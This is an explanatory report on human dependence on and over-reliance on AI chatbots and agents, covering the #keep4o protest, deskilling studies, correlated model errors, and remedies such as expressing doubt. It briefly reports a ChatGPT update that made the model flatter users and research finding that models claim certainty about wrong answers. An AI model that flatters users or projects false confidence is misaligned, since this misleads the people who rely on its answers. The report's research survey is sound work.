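On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Thousands of people protested online, many under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company brought GPT-4o back as an option. It retired the model from ChatGPT for good in February 2026, saying that only about 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day.

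Lai analysed 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag on X between August 6 and 14. About 27 percent showed attachment to the model, and about 13 percent showed what Lai calls instrumental dependency, or deep integration into people's work. About 6 percent showed both. One person called losing GPT-4o without notice "a huge blow to business." Another had named the model Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

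The 13 percent figure probably overstates dependence at work. Only 55 posts, or 3.7 percent, fell into the category for productivity and automating tasks. Most of the other posts counted as instrumental must have come from a category for people who felt valued, confident or understood when using the model, which sounds closer to attachment.

These percentages don't describe ChatGPT's users in general. The posts came from 381 accounts, a tiny fraction of them. Ten accounts wrote 28 percent of the posts, and one account wrote 79 posts. People who preferred GPT-5 or hadn't noticed the change had no reason to use the hashtag. Many of those who used it were trying to change OpenAI's mind. Of the 598 replies in the sample, 231 were to Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. People trying to persuade the company had a reason to describe their loss as strongly as they could, though that doesn't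 mean they were insincere.

Lai also tested whether people who felt they had lost a choice were more likely to protest about their rights as users. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 28 percent used the language of rights, compared with 15 percent of other posts. The share was still 15 percent among 41 posts that plainly said a choice had gone, and rose to 52 percent only among the 31 posts with the strongest wording, such as "forced" or "imposed". Someone who writes that a company forced a change on them is already complaining about how it treated them, so the two measures partly overlap. Expressions of grief did not become more common as the wording about lost choice grew stronger.

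The protesters often valued continuity most, but OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after its launch in May 2024. Rui had therefore already changed several times, apparently without becoming someone else. People seem able to accept a good deal of gradual change under a familiar name. This change seems to have felt like a death because it combined a new name, a sudden difference in tone and the loss of any way back, though Lai's study can't separate the effects of these causes.

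*The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026), a study of the companion app Character AI, matches each user review to the version of the app available when the person wrote it. Researchers could use such data to compare the updates that upset people with the ones that hardly anyone mentioned, which they can't do with posts from a single protest.

### Two weeks without AI

Losing one model may cause grief, but *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that people became less lonely and socialized more when they gave up AI assistants altogether. The researchers recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services.

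Those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely than those who stopped for a day. The difference was 0.10 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile for loneliness to about the 46th. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference was still present, at 0.16 standard deviations. The two-week group also saw more people in person and reported more social support. Their mood, general wellbeing and working hours did not change significantly, though the researchers did not measure how much work they got done.

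Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and only about 3 percent of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Giving it up may have led some of them to ask other people for help. In about 8 percent of the comments on how their social lives had changed, people said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for things they would otherwise have asked an AI for. Another 42 percent reported little or no change.

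The result is fairly fragile. One in five people dropped out before the final survey, with a higher rate in the one-day group (26 percent) than in the two-week group (14 percent). About a fifth of those who finished the two weeks had used AI at least once when they shouldn't have. The two-week group could also earn an $80 bonus, compared with less than $6 for the others. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates when they adjusted for the dropouts, but no adjustment can fully correct for people who leave for unknown reasons.

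Even if the effect is real, we can infer little from it about how the #keep4o protesters felt. Everyone in the experiment had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, which would have excluded people who couldn't bear to. They also knew when they would get it back, and that their assistant would probably be much the same. The protesters had not agreed to the change and had no date when it would be reversed. Reactance, psychologists' term for the urge to resist when someone takes away a freedom, applies much more to them than to paid volunteers.

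The two groups also lost different things. People with no AI at all had a reason to ask a colleague, whereas people who lost GPT-4o could keep their old habit with GPT-5, even if they liked it less. Average loneliness fell slightly in the experiment, but that is compatible with severe distress in a few people, especially if those people never signed up. The experiment therefore doesn't show that companies can withdraw a companion without harm, and the protest doesn't show that most people would suffer without a chatbot.

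### Bans and outages

Users in Italy lost access to ChatGPT for most of April 2023, after the country's data protection authority acted against it. Three studies used records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to examine how much work Italian programmers did without ChatGPT.

- *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that their output fell by about 50 percent in the first two business days.
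- *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of their work, although they resolved fewer reported problems. Less experienced programmers became more productive.
- *Beyond Code* (2025) found that the productivity of novices fell by 15 percent and had not fully recovered four weeks after the ban ended.

The first result covers only two days, when people may have been looking for a way around the ban or waiting to see if it would last. The results for beginners contradict each other, perhaps because the studies measured output and experience differently. Beginners who stop pasting in generated code might produce less code, or they might spend less time fixing it. Both later studies found that experienced programmers were largely unaffected.

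That is only mildly reassuring now. When the ban began, ChatGPT was four months old and most programmers still remembered working without it. Many now leave whole tasks to AI agents, and some have never worked any other way. A similar ban in late 2026 would probably be much more disruptive, but the Italian studies can't show by how much.

Evidence on ordinary outages is even thinner. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) is a diary study of knowledge workers who went without LLMs. Diaries can record which tasks people postpone and which they do by hand, but a planned withdrawal differs from an unexpected outage just before a deadline. Users notice an outage and know they need another way to do the work, but after a silent update they may carry on as before.

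### What providers promise

After the update that made ChatGPT flatter users, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle changes to ChatGPT's models and to list their known limitations. It also said it would treat problems with a model's personality or reliability as reasons to block a release, and would sometimes let volunteers test a new version first. These promises did not give users a right to keep an old version, and three months later the company removed GPT-4o when it announced GPT-5.

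Notice has improved somewhat since then. OpenAI told ChatGPT users about two weeks before it retired GPT-4o in February 2026. That is long enough to save old conversations, but short for someone who has built a business routine around the model. Companies tend to give more time to developers who build their own products on a model. In 2025, Anthropic's published policy was to give them at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. Some providers also redirect requests to another model, as Google did when it retired Gemini 3.5 Flash. This keeps a developer's product running, but it can hide the change from the people who use it.

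Developers can usually choose a fixed version of a model, identified by date. In June 2026, four months after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, developers could still request the version dated August 6, 2024. People who use a chatbot through its app rarely have this option, even if they can pick a model by name.

Even a dated version may not stay the same. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment that used that same dated version of GPT-4o to evaluate other AI agents. In May 2026, the model's preferences had a strong average effect on the agents over eight runs. In June, the researchers repeated the experiment with the same settings and found no effect in any of the eight runs. They concluded that OpenAI must have changed the model without announcing it. This is a single case, and changes to the software or chips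 that run the model could also explain the result. Either way, choosing a fixed version would not have protected a developer from the change.

Companies have promised less about access to models after they retire them. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to keeping the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. That makes it possible to bring a model back but doesn't oblige Anthropic to do so. Lai suggests that companies offer archives, optional access to old models, or ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model.

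The surest way for users to keep a model is to download one with open weights and run it on their own computers. No company can then change or withdraw their copy, but they also keep its errors and miss later improvements.

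## How does dependence make failures worse?

Dependence makes a system's failures worse because people who depend on the system are less able to manage without it. Their results are good in normal conditions but get much worse when conditions change.

Suppose a clerk who assesses insurance claims used to get 80 percent of them right. With an AI system she gets 95 percent right, but after two years her success without it has decayed to 65 percent. The system is down on 5 percent of days. The table compares her with a clerk who never had the system and one who uses it but has somehow kept her old skill (all the figures are invented):

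| | System working | System down | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never had the system | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Uses it and has lost skill | 95% | 65% | 93.5% |
| Uses it and has kept her skill | 95% | 80% | 94.25% |

When the system is down, the dependent clerk makes 35 errors in 100 claims, compared with 20 before she had it. Yet her average accuracy is still far higher than before. If the system is down on a share f of days, her average is 95 − 30f percent, which stays above her old average of 80 unless the system is down at least half the time. Her lost skill lowers the average by only 0.75 points, so her employer would probably never notice it in the yearly figures.

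The average error rate is a good guide if every error does about the same harm. But suppose an error does k times as much harm on a day when the system is down. If an error on an ordinary day counts as one unit of harm, the dependent clerk's errors do 4.75 + 1.75k units per 100 claims, and those of the clerk who never had the system do 19 + k. Dependence is therefore worse when k is above 19. That is unlikely for insurance claims but plausible for an aircraft whose autopilot disconnects in a storm, because the conditions that make the autopilot disconnect also make mistakes more dangerous. Thousands of slightly better ordinary flights don't make up for one mistake that kills everyone on board.

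The example also depends on the clerk knowing when the system has failed. If a failed system still gives plausible answers, she may accept them, just as people in the gauge experiments missed most of a steady machine's failures. Her success rate could then fall well below 65 percent.

### Skills that fade and skills that never form

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating industrial plants can erode the skills operators need when the automation fails. Designers automate whatever they can, then leave the operator to watch the machine and take over if it fails. But someone who only watches gets no practice. An operator who could once move a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments may, after years of watching, overshoot like a novice and make the output swing back and forth. Operators also tend to take over when something is already wrong, which requires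 more skill than usual. The paper's best-known irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because people so rarely have to step in.

Bainbridge also worried that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never learn those skills. Someone who never learned a skill is as helpless as someone who has lost it, but researchers have to test for the two problems differently.

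The best-known evidence that people lose skills to modern AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for spotting growths, comparing colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 unaided procedures before and 22.4 percent of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

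The researchers did not randomize who had AI or when, so other changes could explain the fall. The patients may have differed between the two periods, for example if doctors began using AI for those most likely to have adenomas and worked unaided on the rest. The fall remained after statistical adjustment, with the odds of finding an adenoma 0.69 times as high as before, but researchers can adjust only for differences they recorded.

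A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, performed before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped. They counted procedures in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres, whether or not it was an adenoma.

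| Share of colonoscopies with a growth found | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| All 13 | 29.7% | 31.5% | 30.0% |

Between the first and last phases, six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed the same. For the experienced doctors, the 95 percent interval for the change in odds runs from 0.76 to 1.12. This excludes a fall as large as the one in the Polish study, although the two studies counted different things.

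Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss may therefore be temporary. If so, the Polish doctors may have become less watchful without losing the ability to recognise an adenoma.

However, the Norwegian result is less reassuring than it looks. The experienced doctors found no more growths with AI than without it, so they may never have depended on it. The less experienced doctors did benefit, but they had gained about 17 months of experience between the first phase and the last, which could hide a loss of skill. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase.

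Learning with AI does not necessarily prevent people from developing a skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with AI had better quality measures in their later colonoscopies than doctors who trained without it. But the study used past records from only six doctors.

Experiments with programmers give stronger evidence that AI can stop people from learning something new. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an experiment from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a set of programming tools none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

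The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point test, a gap of about 15 percentage points. (The paper gives the gap as 17 percent, and Anthropic's summary gives averages of 50 and 67 percent.) The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a programmer most needs to check an AI's work. The programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them how. The AI group didn't finish significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

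How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Seven people asked it only about concepts and scored 65 percent on average, roughly the same as the group without AI. Four people had it write everything and scored 39 percent, and they finished only two or three minutes sooner than the seven. These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the seven may have been more interested in learning. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it doesn't measure how much either group would have known a month later.

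Some of the strongest evidence of dependence came from the experiment's pilots. In the first, 35 percent of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. After the researchers gave stricter instructions, about 25 percent still did. For the main experiment, the researchers recruited through a different company and checked screen recordings.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested whether people understand code that an AI agent has written for them. They asked 54 computer science students to build a web game similar to noughts and crosses. One group had an agent that edited their code directly, while the other had a chatbot that offered only short, generic examples. The agent group built more accurate games but did much worse on questions about their own code. Both groups then had to add features to their games with only the chatbot to help.

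The agent group did slightly better at this, which seems to count against dependence, but they also started with better code. When Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the first version, the agent group did worse. The unadjusted result is the fairer guide to how people will cope right after their agent fails, because they do have the better code at that point. The adjusted result is a better guide to how they would cope with code of a given quality, such as a program that was already in trouble when the agent failed.

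The same concern applies to schools. Bastani and colleagues studied pupils who used a chatbot for mathematics and then lost access to it. Their 2025 paper, which *Mentorship, Interrupted* (2026) cites, concludes that generative AI can harm learning if it has no guardrails. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that in experiments of this kind, AI often improves people's work while they have it but leaves their later unaided ability unchanged or lower. The effect depends heavily on how the AI interacts with them. The paper notes that these experiments don't prove that AI is eroding learning at scale.

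Two other studies suggest that the harm depends on whether AI replaces a person's own thinking. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI help on request, then alone again. Those who asked for help did worse once it was removed. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website. Stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those linked to elite contests. Neither result proves that AI caused the difference, because struggling people may have been more likely to use it.

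### Taking over after a failure

People who keep their skills may still be slow to recover from a failure, because they have lost track of what the system was doing. Someone who takes over from a failed machine may have only seconds to catch up, whereas Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process.

In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments to test whether this problem grows as machines do more of the work. A machine can gather information, analyse it, choose an action or carry the action out, and what the researchers called its "degree of automation" rises as it does more of these things or does them more fully. For each experiment, they ranked the machines by degree of automation and by how well people performed with them, then measured how closely the two rankings matched. A score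 of 1 means the rankings were the same, and −1 means they were opposite.

More automation tended to improve performance when the machine worked (average score 0.51), but to worsen it after the machine failed completely and people had to do the job by hand (−0.34). People's awareness of the situation also tended to fall as automation rose (−0.29). Onnasch and colleagues call this trade-off the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall harder.

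The trade-off looked much steeper when a machine that only analysed information was compared with one that also chose what to do. The average score after a failure was then −0.90, but that figure deserves less weight because it appears to rest on only two experiments. All these averages also combine rankings, so they measure how consistently people did worse after a failure but not how much worse.

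Most of the participants in these studies were students doing simplified tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant, where a computer system helped them carry out procedures with varying degrees of automation. More automation did not make the crews worse at handling failures, and they became more aware of the situation. Jamieson and Skraaning had already argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so that results from one cannot predict performance in the other.

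Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the system helping the crews never failed. A valve in the plant did, and it would be unsurprising if a working assistant helped people deal with a broken valve. They also pointed out that each condition had only eight crews, and that in the awareness test, crews had to identify which measurements were important, not give their values. The crews themselves reported feeling more out of touch as automation increased.

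The reply is right that this did not test what happens when the automation itself fails. But only three of the 18 experiments in the original analysis used professionals, so there is little evidence that the effect holds for trained people in realistic work. Wickens and colleagues accept that this question remains open.

If the effect carries over to language models, AI agents should be the hardest systems to take over from, because they gather information, analyse it, choose an action and carry it out. Suppose an agent has ordered a shop's stock for six months and stops working the week before Christmas. The owner may still know how to order stock, but first has to find out what the agent has already bought, from whom, and why it switched suppliers in October.

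### When many people's systems fail together

When many people depend on the same AI system, its mistakes can affect all of them at once and are harder to catch. If a thousand clinics each use a different system that misreads 1 percent of scans, and the errors are unrelated, about ten clinics will misread any given kind of scan, and the other 990 can offer a second opinion. If they all use the same system, the average error rate is the same, but all of them will misread one kind of scan in 100, and none can catch the others' mistakes.

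Kleinberg and Raghavan called this problem "algorithmic monoculture" in 2021. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) explains, they showed that a shared scoring rule can seem best to each organisation that adopts it, yet leave society worse off than if everyone used noisier, independent judges. For example, a bank might sensibly choose the most accurate program for assessing loans, but if every bank chooses the same program, an applicant it misjudges will be misjudged by all of them.

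Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had guessed randomly among the three wrong options. On a second set, where most questions had more options, they agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with about 13 percent by chance.

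Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. If that pattern has continued, the best models of late 2026 may be among the least useful for checking one another.

Shared errors matter to someone who asks a second chatbot to confirm the first one's answer. Suppose each chatbot is wrong on 10 of 100 questions with four options. If their errors were independent and random, both would be wrong on one question in 100, and they would give the same wrong answer on about one in 300. Now suppose that both tend to get the same hard questions wrong, so that both are wrong on five in 100, and that they give the same wrong answer on 60 percent of these. The user would then get a false confirmation on three questions in 100, nine times as often as with independent errors. A second opinion is still worth having, since the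 chatbots would disagree on many of the errors, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Kim and colleagues found the same problem when one model graded others. The grader tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as right whenever it would have made the same mistake.

They also simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants its model ranked highest. If 20 firms chose at random, only about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. Careful human recruiters would presumably have rejected many of these applicants too, as poor fits for the job, so the 20 percent does not measure unfair exclusion. Peng and Garg have also argued that a shared model can benefit applicants on average, because those who get offers have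 more to choose from.

Newer studies also find that different models tend to make the same mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) notes that models from different providers give identical wrong answers more often than chance would predict for each pair. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study by Nogueira and colleagues in which 12 models wrote programs for 224 problems. The programs tended to fail the same tests, and a majority vote among five models improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent.

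*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) challenges how researchers interpret such results, arguing that whether models agree "too much" depends on how often we would expect independent models to agree, and on which models and questions we include. If a question has one tempting wrong answer, unrelated models will often choose it, as will people who have never met. This is a good objection to the claim that similar training has made models agree. It matters less to someone seeking a second opinion, who gets the same false confirmation whether the models agree because of their training or because the wrong answer is tempting.

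### When one agent's error passes to the next

Errors can also spread along a chain of agents, each of which works from the last one's output. If every step must succeed and failures are independent, the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances for each step. Ten steps that each succeed 99 percent of the time give

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

If one of those steps becomes unstable and succeeds only 70 percent of the time, the result is

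0.99⁹ × 0.70 ≈ 0.64

Suppose an agent that reads invoices sometimes mistakes dollars for euros. Even if later agents correctly convert the amount, match it to the supplier and schedule the payment, the supplier will get the wrong sum. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) notes that a single false statement can spread through a chain in this way, and that systems with several agents often fail where one agent hands work to another or checks its work. A checking agent that runs on the same model may misread the invoice too.

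Multiplying the success rates of individual steps doesn't always predict how often a whole task succeeds. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested agents on long sequences of requests to other software. GPT-5.5 completed individual segments 94.9 percent of the time. That predicts about 35 percent success over 20 segments, but the actual rate was 72.7 percent. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, which ignored earlier slips that didn't affect later work. The rest probably reflects real competence.

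Other tests show agents getting worse as they go. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), the share of correct steps fell from 58 percent in the first third of long tasks to 44 percent in the last third, and agents rarely recovered after a first error. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), the average success rate of ten models was 76.3 percent on short tasks, 50.5 percent on long ones, and 52.1 percent on very long ones. The paper also reports that agents tend to persist in their errors.

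These results are compatible if errors cluster in runs that have already gone wrong. The other runs then contain fewer errors, so more runs succeed than the multiplication predicts. A long chain may finish correctly quite often, but a run that goes wrong early can contain many errors by the end. The person repairing it may see only the final list of payments, and needs to understand each step to find where the trouble began. Someone who has left those steps to agents for a year may no longer be able to do that.

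### Have people always given up skills to their tools?

People have always let tools take over some of their skills, and most don't regret it. In *The Evolution of Information Seeking in Software Development* (2024), one developer compared AI tools to the arrival of calculators, although many others worried about relying on AI too much or losing the ability to solve problems. The comparison is a fair objection to treating every lost skill as a harm. Shen and Tamkin left writing code out of their quiz, partly because they expected remembering exact syntax to matter less as AI tools spread.

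Calculators are unusually safe to depend on. They are reliable, and they usually fail visibly, with a blank screen, which fits Bainbridge's advice that "automatic systems should fail obviously". The owner can also borrow another calculator, which will not have broken for the same reason. A chatbot's errors are harder to spot, and another chatbot may make the same ones.

Losing a skill to automation matters less when people can stop if the system fails. If an industrial process is simple and cheap to shut down, Bainbridge proposes shutting it down automatically, so the operator doesn't need the skill to rescue it. Someone who uses AI to write birthday invitations can wait until the next day if it fails. But a pilot cannot stop in mid-air, and a doctor would not want to stop halfway through a colonoscopy.

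Some people who rely on AI had little skill to lose. A traveller who uses a phone to read Hungarian menus is no worse off when the battery dies than before phones could translate. But a professional translator who stops checking the AI's work may lose the ability to notice that it has left out a "not" in a contract. The calculator comparison is weakest in cases like this, where people need the skill they are losing to tell whether the tool has worked.

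## What reduces over-reliance, and would steadier systems help?

Several remedies make people accept fewer wrong answers from an AI system, but none comes close to ending over-reliance. Nearly all of them take time, irritate people or make them reject right answers along with wrong ones. The best-studied remedies are having the system express doubt, making people think before they see its answer, and letting them experience its failures during training.

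### Having the system express doubt

In an experiment published in 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested whether phrases like "I'm not sure, but" make people more careful. They gave 404 people eight hard yes-or-no questions about medicine. Most participants also saw an AI's answers, four right and four wrong. Half of the answers began with first-person doubt for one group and with impersonal doubt, such as "It's unclear, but", for another.

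| What people saw | Final answer matched the AI's | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without doubt | 81% | 64% |
| AI answers, half with impersonal doubt | 78% | 68% |
| AI answers, half with first-person doubt | 75% | 73% |
| No AI answers | 58% | 74% |

Only the first-person wording made a statistically significant difference. The researchers had chosen at random which answers would express doubt, so the doubt didn't indicate which ones were wrong. The wording seems to have worked by making people check. People in the first-person group reported searching the web for 34 percent of the answers that expressed doubt and 23 percent of the others. They rejected more wrong answers without rejecting noticeably more right ones. But they were also less keen to use the system again, and they did no better than people who had no AI, because this AI was wrong half the time.

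Random doubt would be a poor way to reduce over-reliance on a more accurate chatbot. If a chatbot is right 95 percent of the time and expresses doubt about half of its answers at random, its users would have to check 20 doubtful answers for every error they found. Doubt is much more useful when it is mainly about wrong answers, but language models have been bad at expressing it selectively. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) describes earlier findings that models answering in English were less accurate when they sounded certain. According to *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), models seldom expressed doubt unprompted, and when asked how confident they were, they often claimed certainty about wrong answers. People relied on 96 percent of answers that began "I am certain it's" and 4 percent of those that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's".

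Newer models' confidence matches their overall accuracy more closely, but in the Princeton tests it was still a poor guide to which answers were right. Training may be part of the reason. Ibrahim and colleagues note that the people who rate answers for developers often prefer confident ones, whether or not they are right. Training a model on these ratings may therefore make it express less doubt.

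A follow-up experiment tested how much detail a system should give about its uncertainty. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight medical questions with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw a bar showing the model's uncertainty about the whole answer, another saw a diagram with an uncertainty figure for each step of the reasoning, and a third saw uncertain words shaded red.

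| Doubt shown for | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| The whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Each reasoning step | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Each word | 89% | 57% | 65% |

None of the three displays made people more accurate, and shading the words made people agree with the AI more often overall. One possible reason is that the shading reflects how likely the model was to choose each word, not whether the claim is true. If "doctor" and "physician" are about equally likely, neither word gets a high probability, even though the claim may be correct. Readers may also have taken the unshaded words as confirmed.

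The diagram had a different drawback, which was that people who saw it checked less. They clicked on a source for 32 percent of questions, compared with 56 percent for people who were shown no sign of uncertainty, and they also searched the web less. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge the answer without looking elsewhere. It seems to have replaced some of their checking, but their accuracy didn't improve.

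Highlighting has worked in other settings. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu's review of about 50 papers for Microsoft, describes a study in which people used a language model to research cars. Highlighting improbable words and numbers more than doubled their accuracy, especially when the model was wrong. In a study of programmers, the same highlighting didn't help, but highlighting code that would probably need editing let them finish sooner. Highlighting may work best when it points to something the user can look up or fix.

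The same review covers ways of making an answer easier to check. When a model criticised its own summaries, people found 50 percent more mistakes in them. Background information from outside the model reduced agreement with wrong answers from 61 to 47 percent, but it also made people more confident in their own judgment, even when the information was wrong. Evidence about the particular answer helps, as the links to sources did in the Theta experiment.

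### Making people think first

Another approach is to make people think before the AI's answer can influence them, using what designers call cognitive forcing functions. These come from medicine and aviation, where a checklist or a pause before a diagnosis interrupts a quick judgment (*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*).

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such measures in an experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient three times out of four. With the first measure, people answered alone and could revise their answer after seeing the AI's. With the second, they waited 30 seconds for its suggestion, and with the third, they saw it only if they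 clicked a button. For comparison, other people got the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and some worked without AI.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | | 64% | 48% |

The measures reduced over-reliance by a quarter but hardly changed overall accuracy. Because the AI was wrong on one question in four, these figures imply that accuracy on the other questions fell from about 72 to 67 percent. That estimate is rough and the fall could be due to chance, but it suggests that people lost most of the benefit by rejecting some good suggestions or never asking for them.

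The effects of the three forcing measures did not differ significantly, so the study doesn't show that answering first is the best. Each has its own drawback. A 30-second wait would add up to 20 minutes a day for someone who asks 40 questions, and answering first doesn't suit someone who uses a chatbot to avoid writing a first draft. People rated the forcing measures as more complex than getting the suggestion immediately. Across the experiment, people who liked and trusted the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. A company that kept the design its users rated highest might therefore keep the one that caused the most over-reliance.

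Buçinca and colleagues also report that people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more, based on a strict score that required both the right ingredient and the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, those people improved by 21 percentage points at identifying the ingredient alone and the others improved by 17, so the measures also helped people who dislike such effort.

### Experiencing failures in training

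People can also learn to check a machine by seeing it fail. In 2008, Elin Bahner and colleagues had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail a few times in training later checked more of the evidence before they accepted its advice, though the training didn't eliminate complacency.

People who see an automated system fail may become more careful only about that kind of failure. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared people who experienced missed alarms in training with people who were only told that failures might occur. Experiencing missed alarms made people watch for faults more carefully and overlook fewer, but it didn't make them check the aid's diagnoses more carefully or follow fewer wrong ones. Similarly, a lawyer who has caught a chatbot inventing a case may look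 up every citation from then on, yet still accept its misleading summary of a real case.

These experiments used only 24 people each, and *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training cannot prevent automation bias. The findings are compatible if training can reduce the bias without eliminating it. Training can also make people rely on AI too little. In *To Err Is AI!*, people who practised finding an AI's faults afterwards followed less of its right advice and got no better at resisting its wrong advice.

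### What has been tested in real use?

None of these experiments tested a remedy on people who were using a chatbot for their own purposes. Kim's and Villavicencio's teams used answers prepared in advance, so participants couldn't ask follow-up questions. Buçinca's AI was simulated, and Bahner's was a fault-finding aid in a laboratory. A chatbot user might check far more than a volunteer paid to answer eight questions if they are asking about their own chest pain, or ignore a warning that the volunteer would read if they are on their thirtieth question of the day.

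Vorvoreanu, Passi and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering appropriate reliance on GenAI*, draw on work to reduce over-reliance in various Microsoft products. They warn that remedies can backfire and urge companies to test them with users. Passi, Vorvoreanu and Kikin-Gil (2025), in *Overreliance risk identification and mitigation framework*, give product teams questions for identifying the risk. This guidance is sensible, but a company can't use it to work out how many errors a given remedy would prevent.

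A chatbot company could test whether expressions of doubt lead people to check answers by showing them to a random half of its users and counting how often each half opened a source. It would also need experts to review a sample of the answers for errors, to learn whether any extra checking caught them. This test would be more useful than another experiment on prepared medical questions because it would include people who have used the chatbot for months and have stopped reading its warnings.

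### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both address reliance in the documents they publish about how they want their models to behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which plays a part in Claude's training, accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, but if they have said they want to improve their programming, Claude should take that into account. When someone turns to Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other people to turn to.

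This is a reasonable test for dependence, but it is harder to apply to over-reliance. People might well endorse a habit of not checking answers because it saves them so much time, even though nobody would endorse accepting a wrong one. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document, so the document is evidence only of what the company wants.

OpenAI reorganised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, around five values on October 29, 2026. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. One of the values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Another value, care, includes doing work that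 people can rely on. These two values can conflict because people have less reason to do the work themselves as the model's work becomes more dependable.

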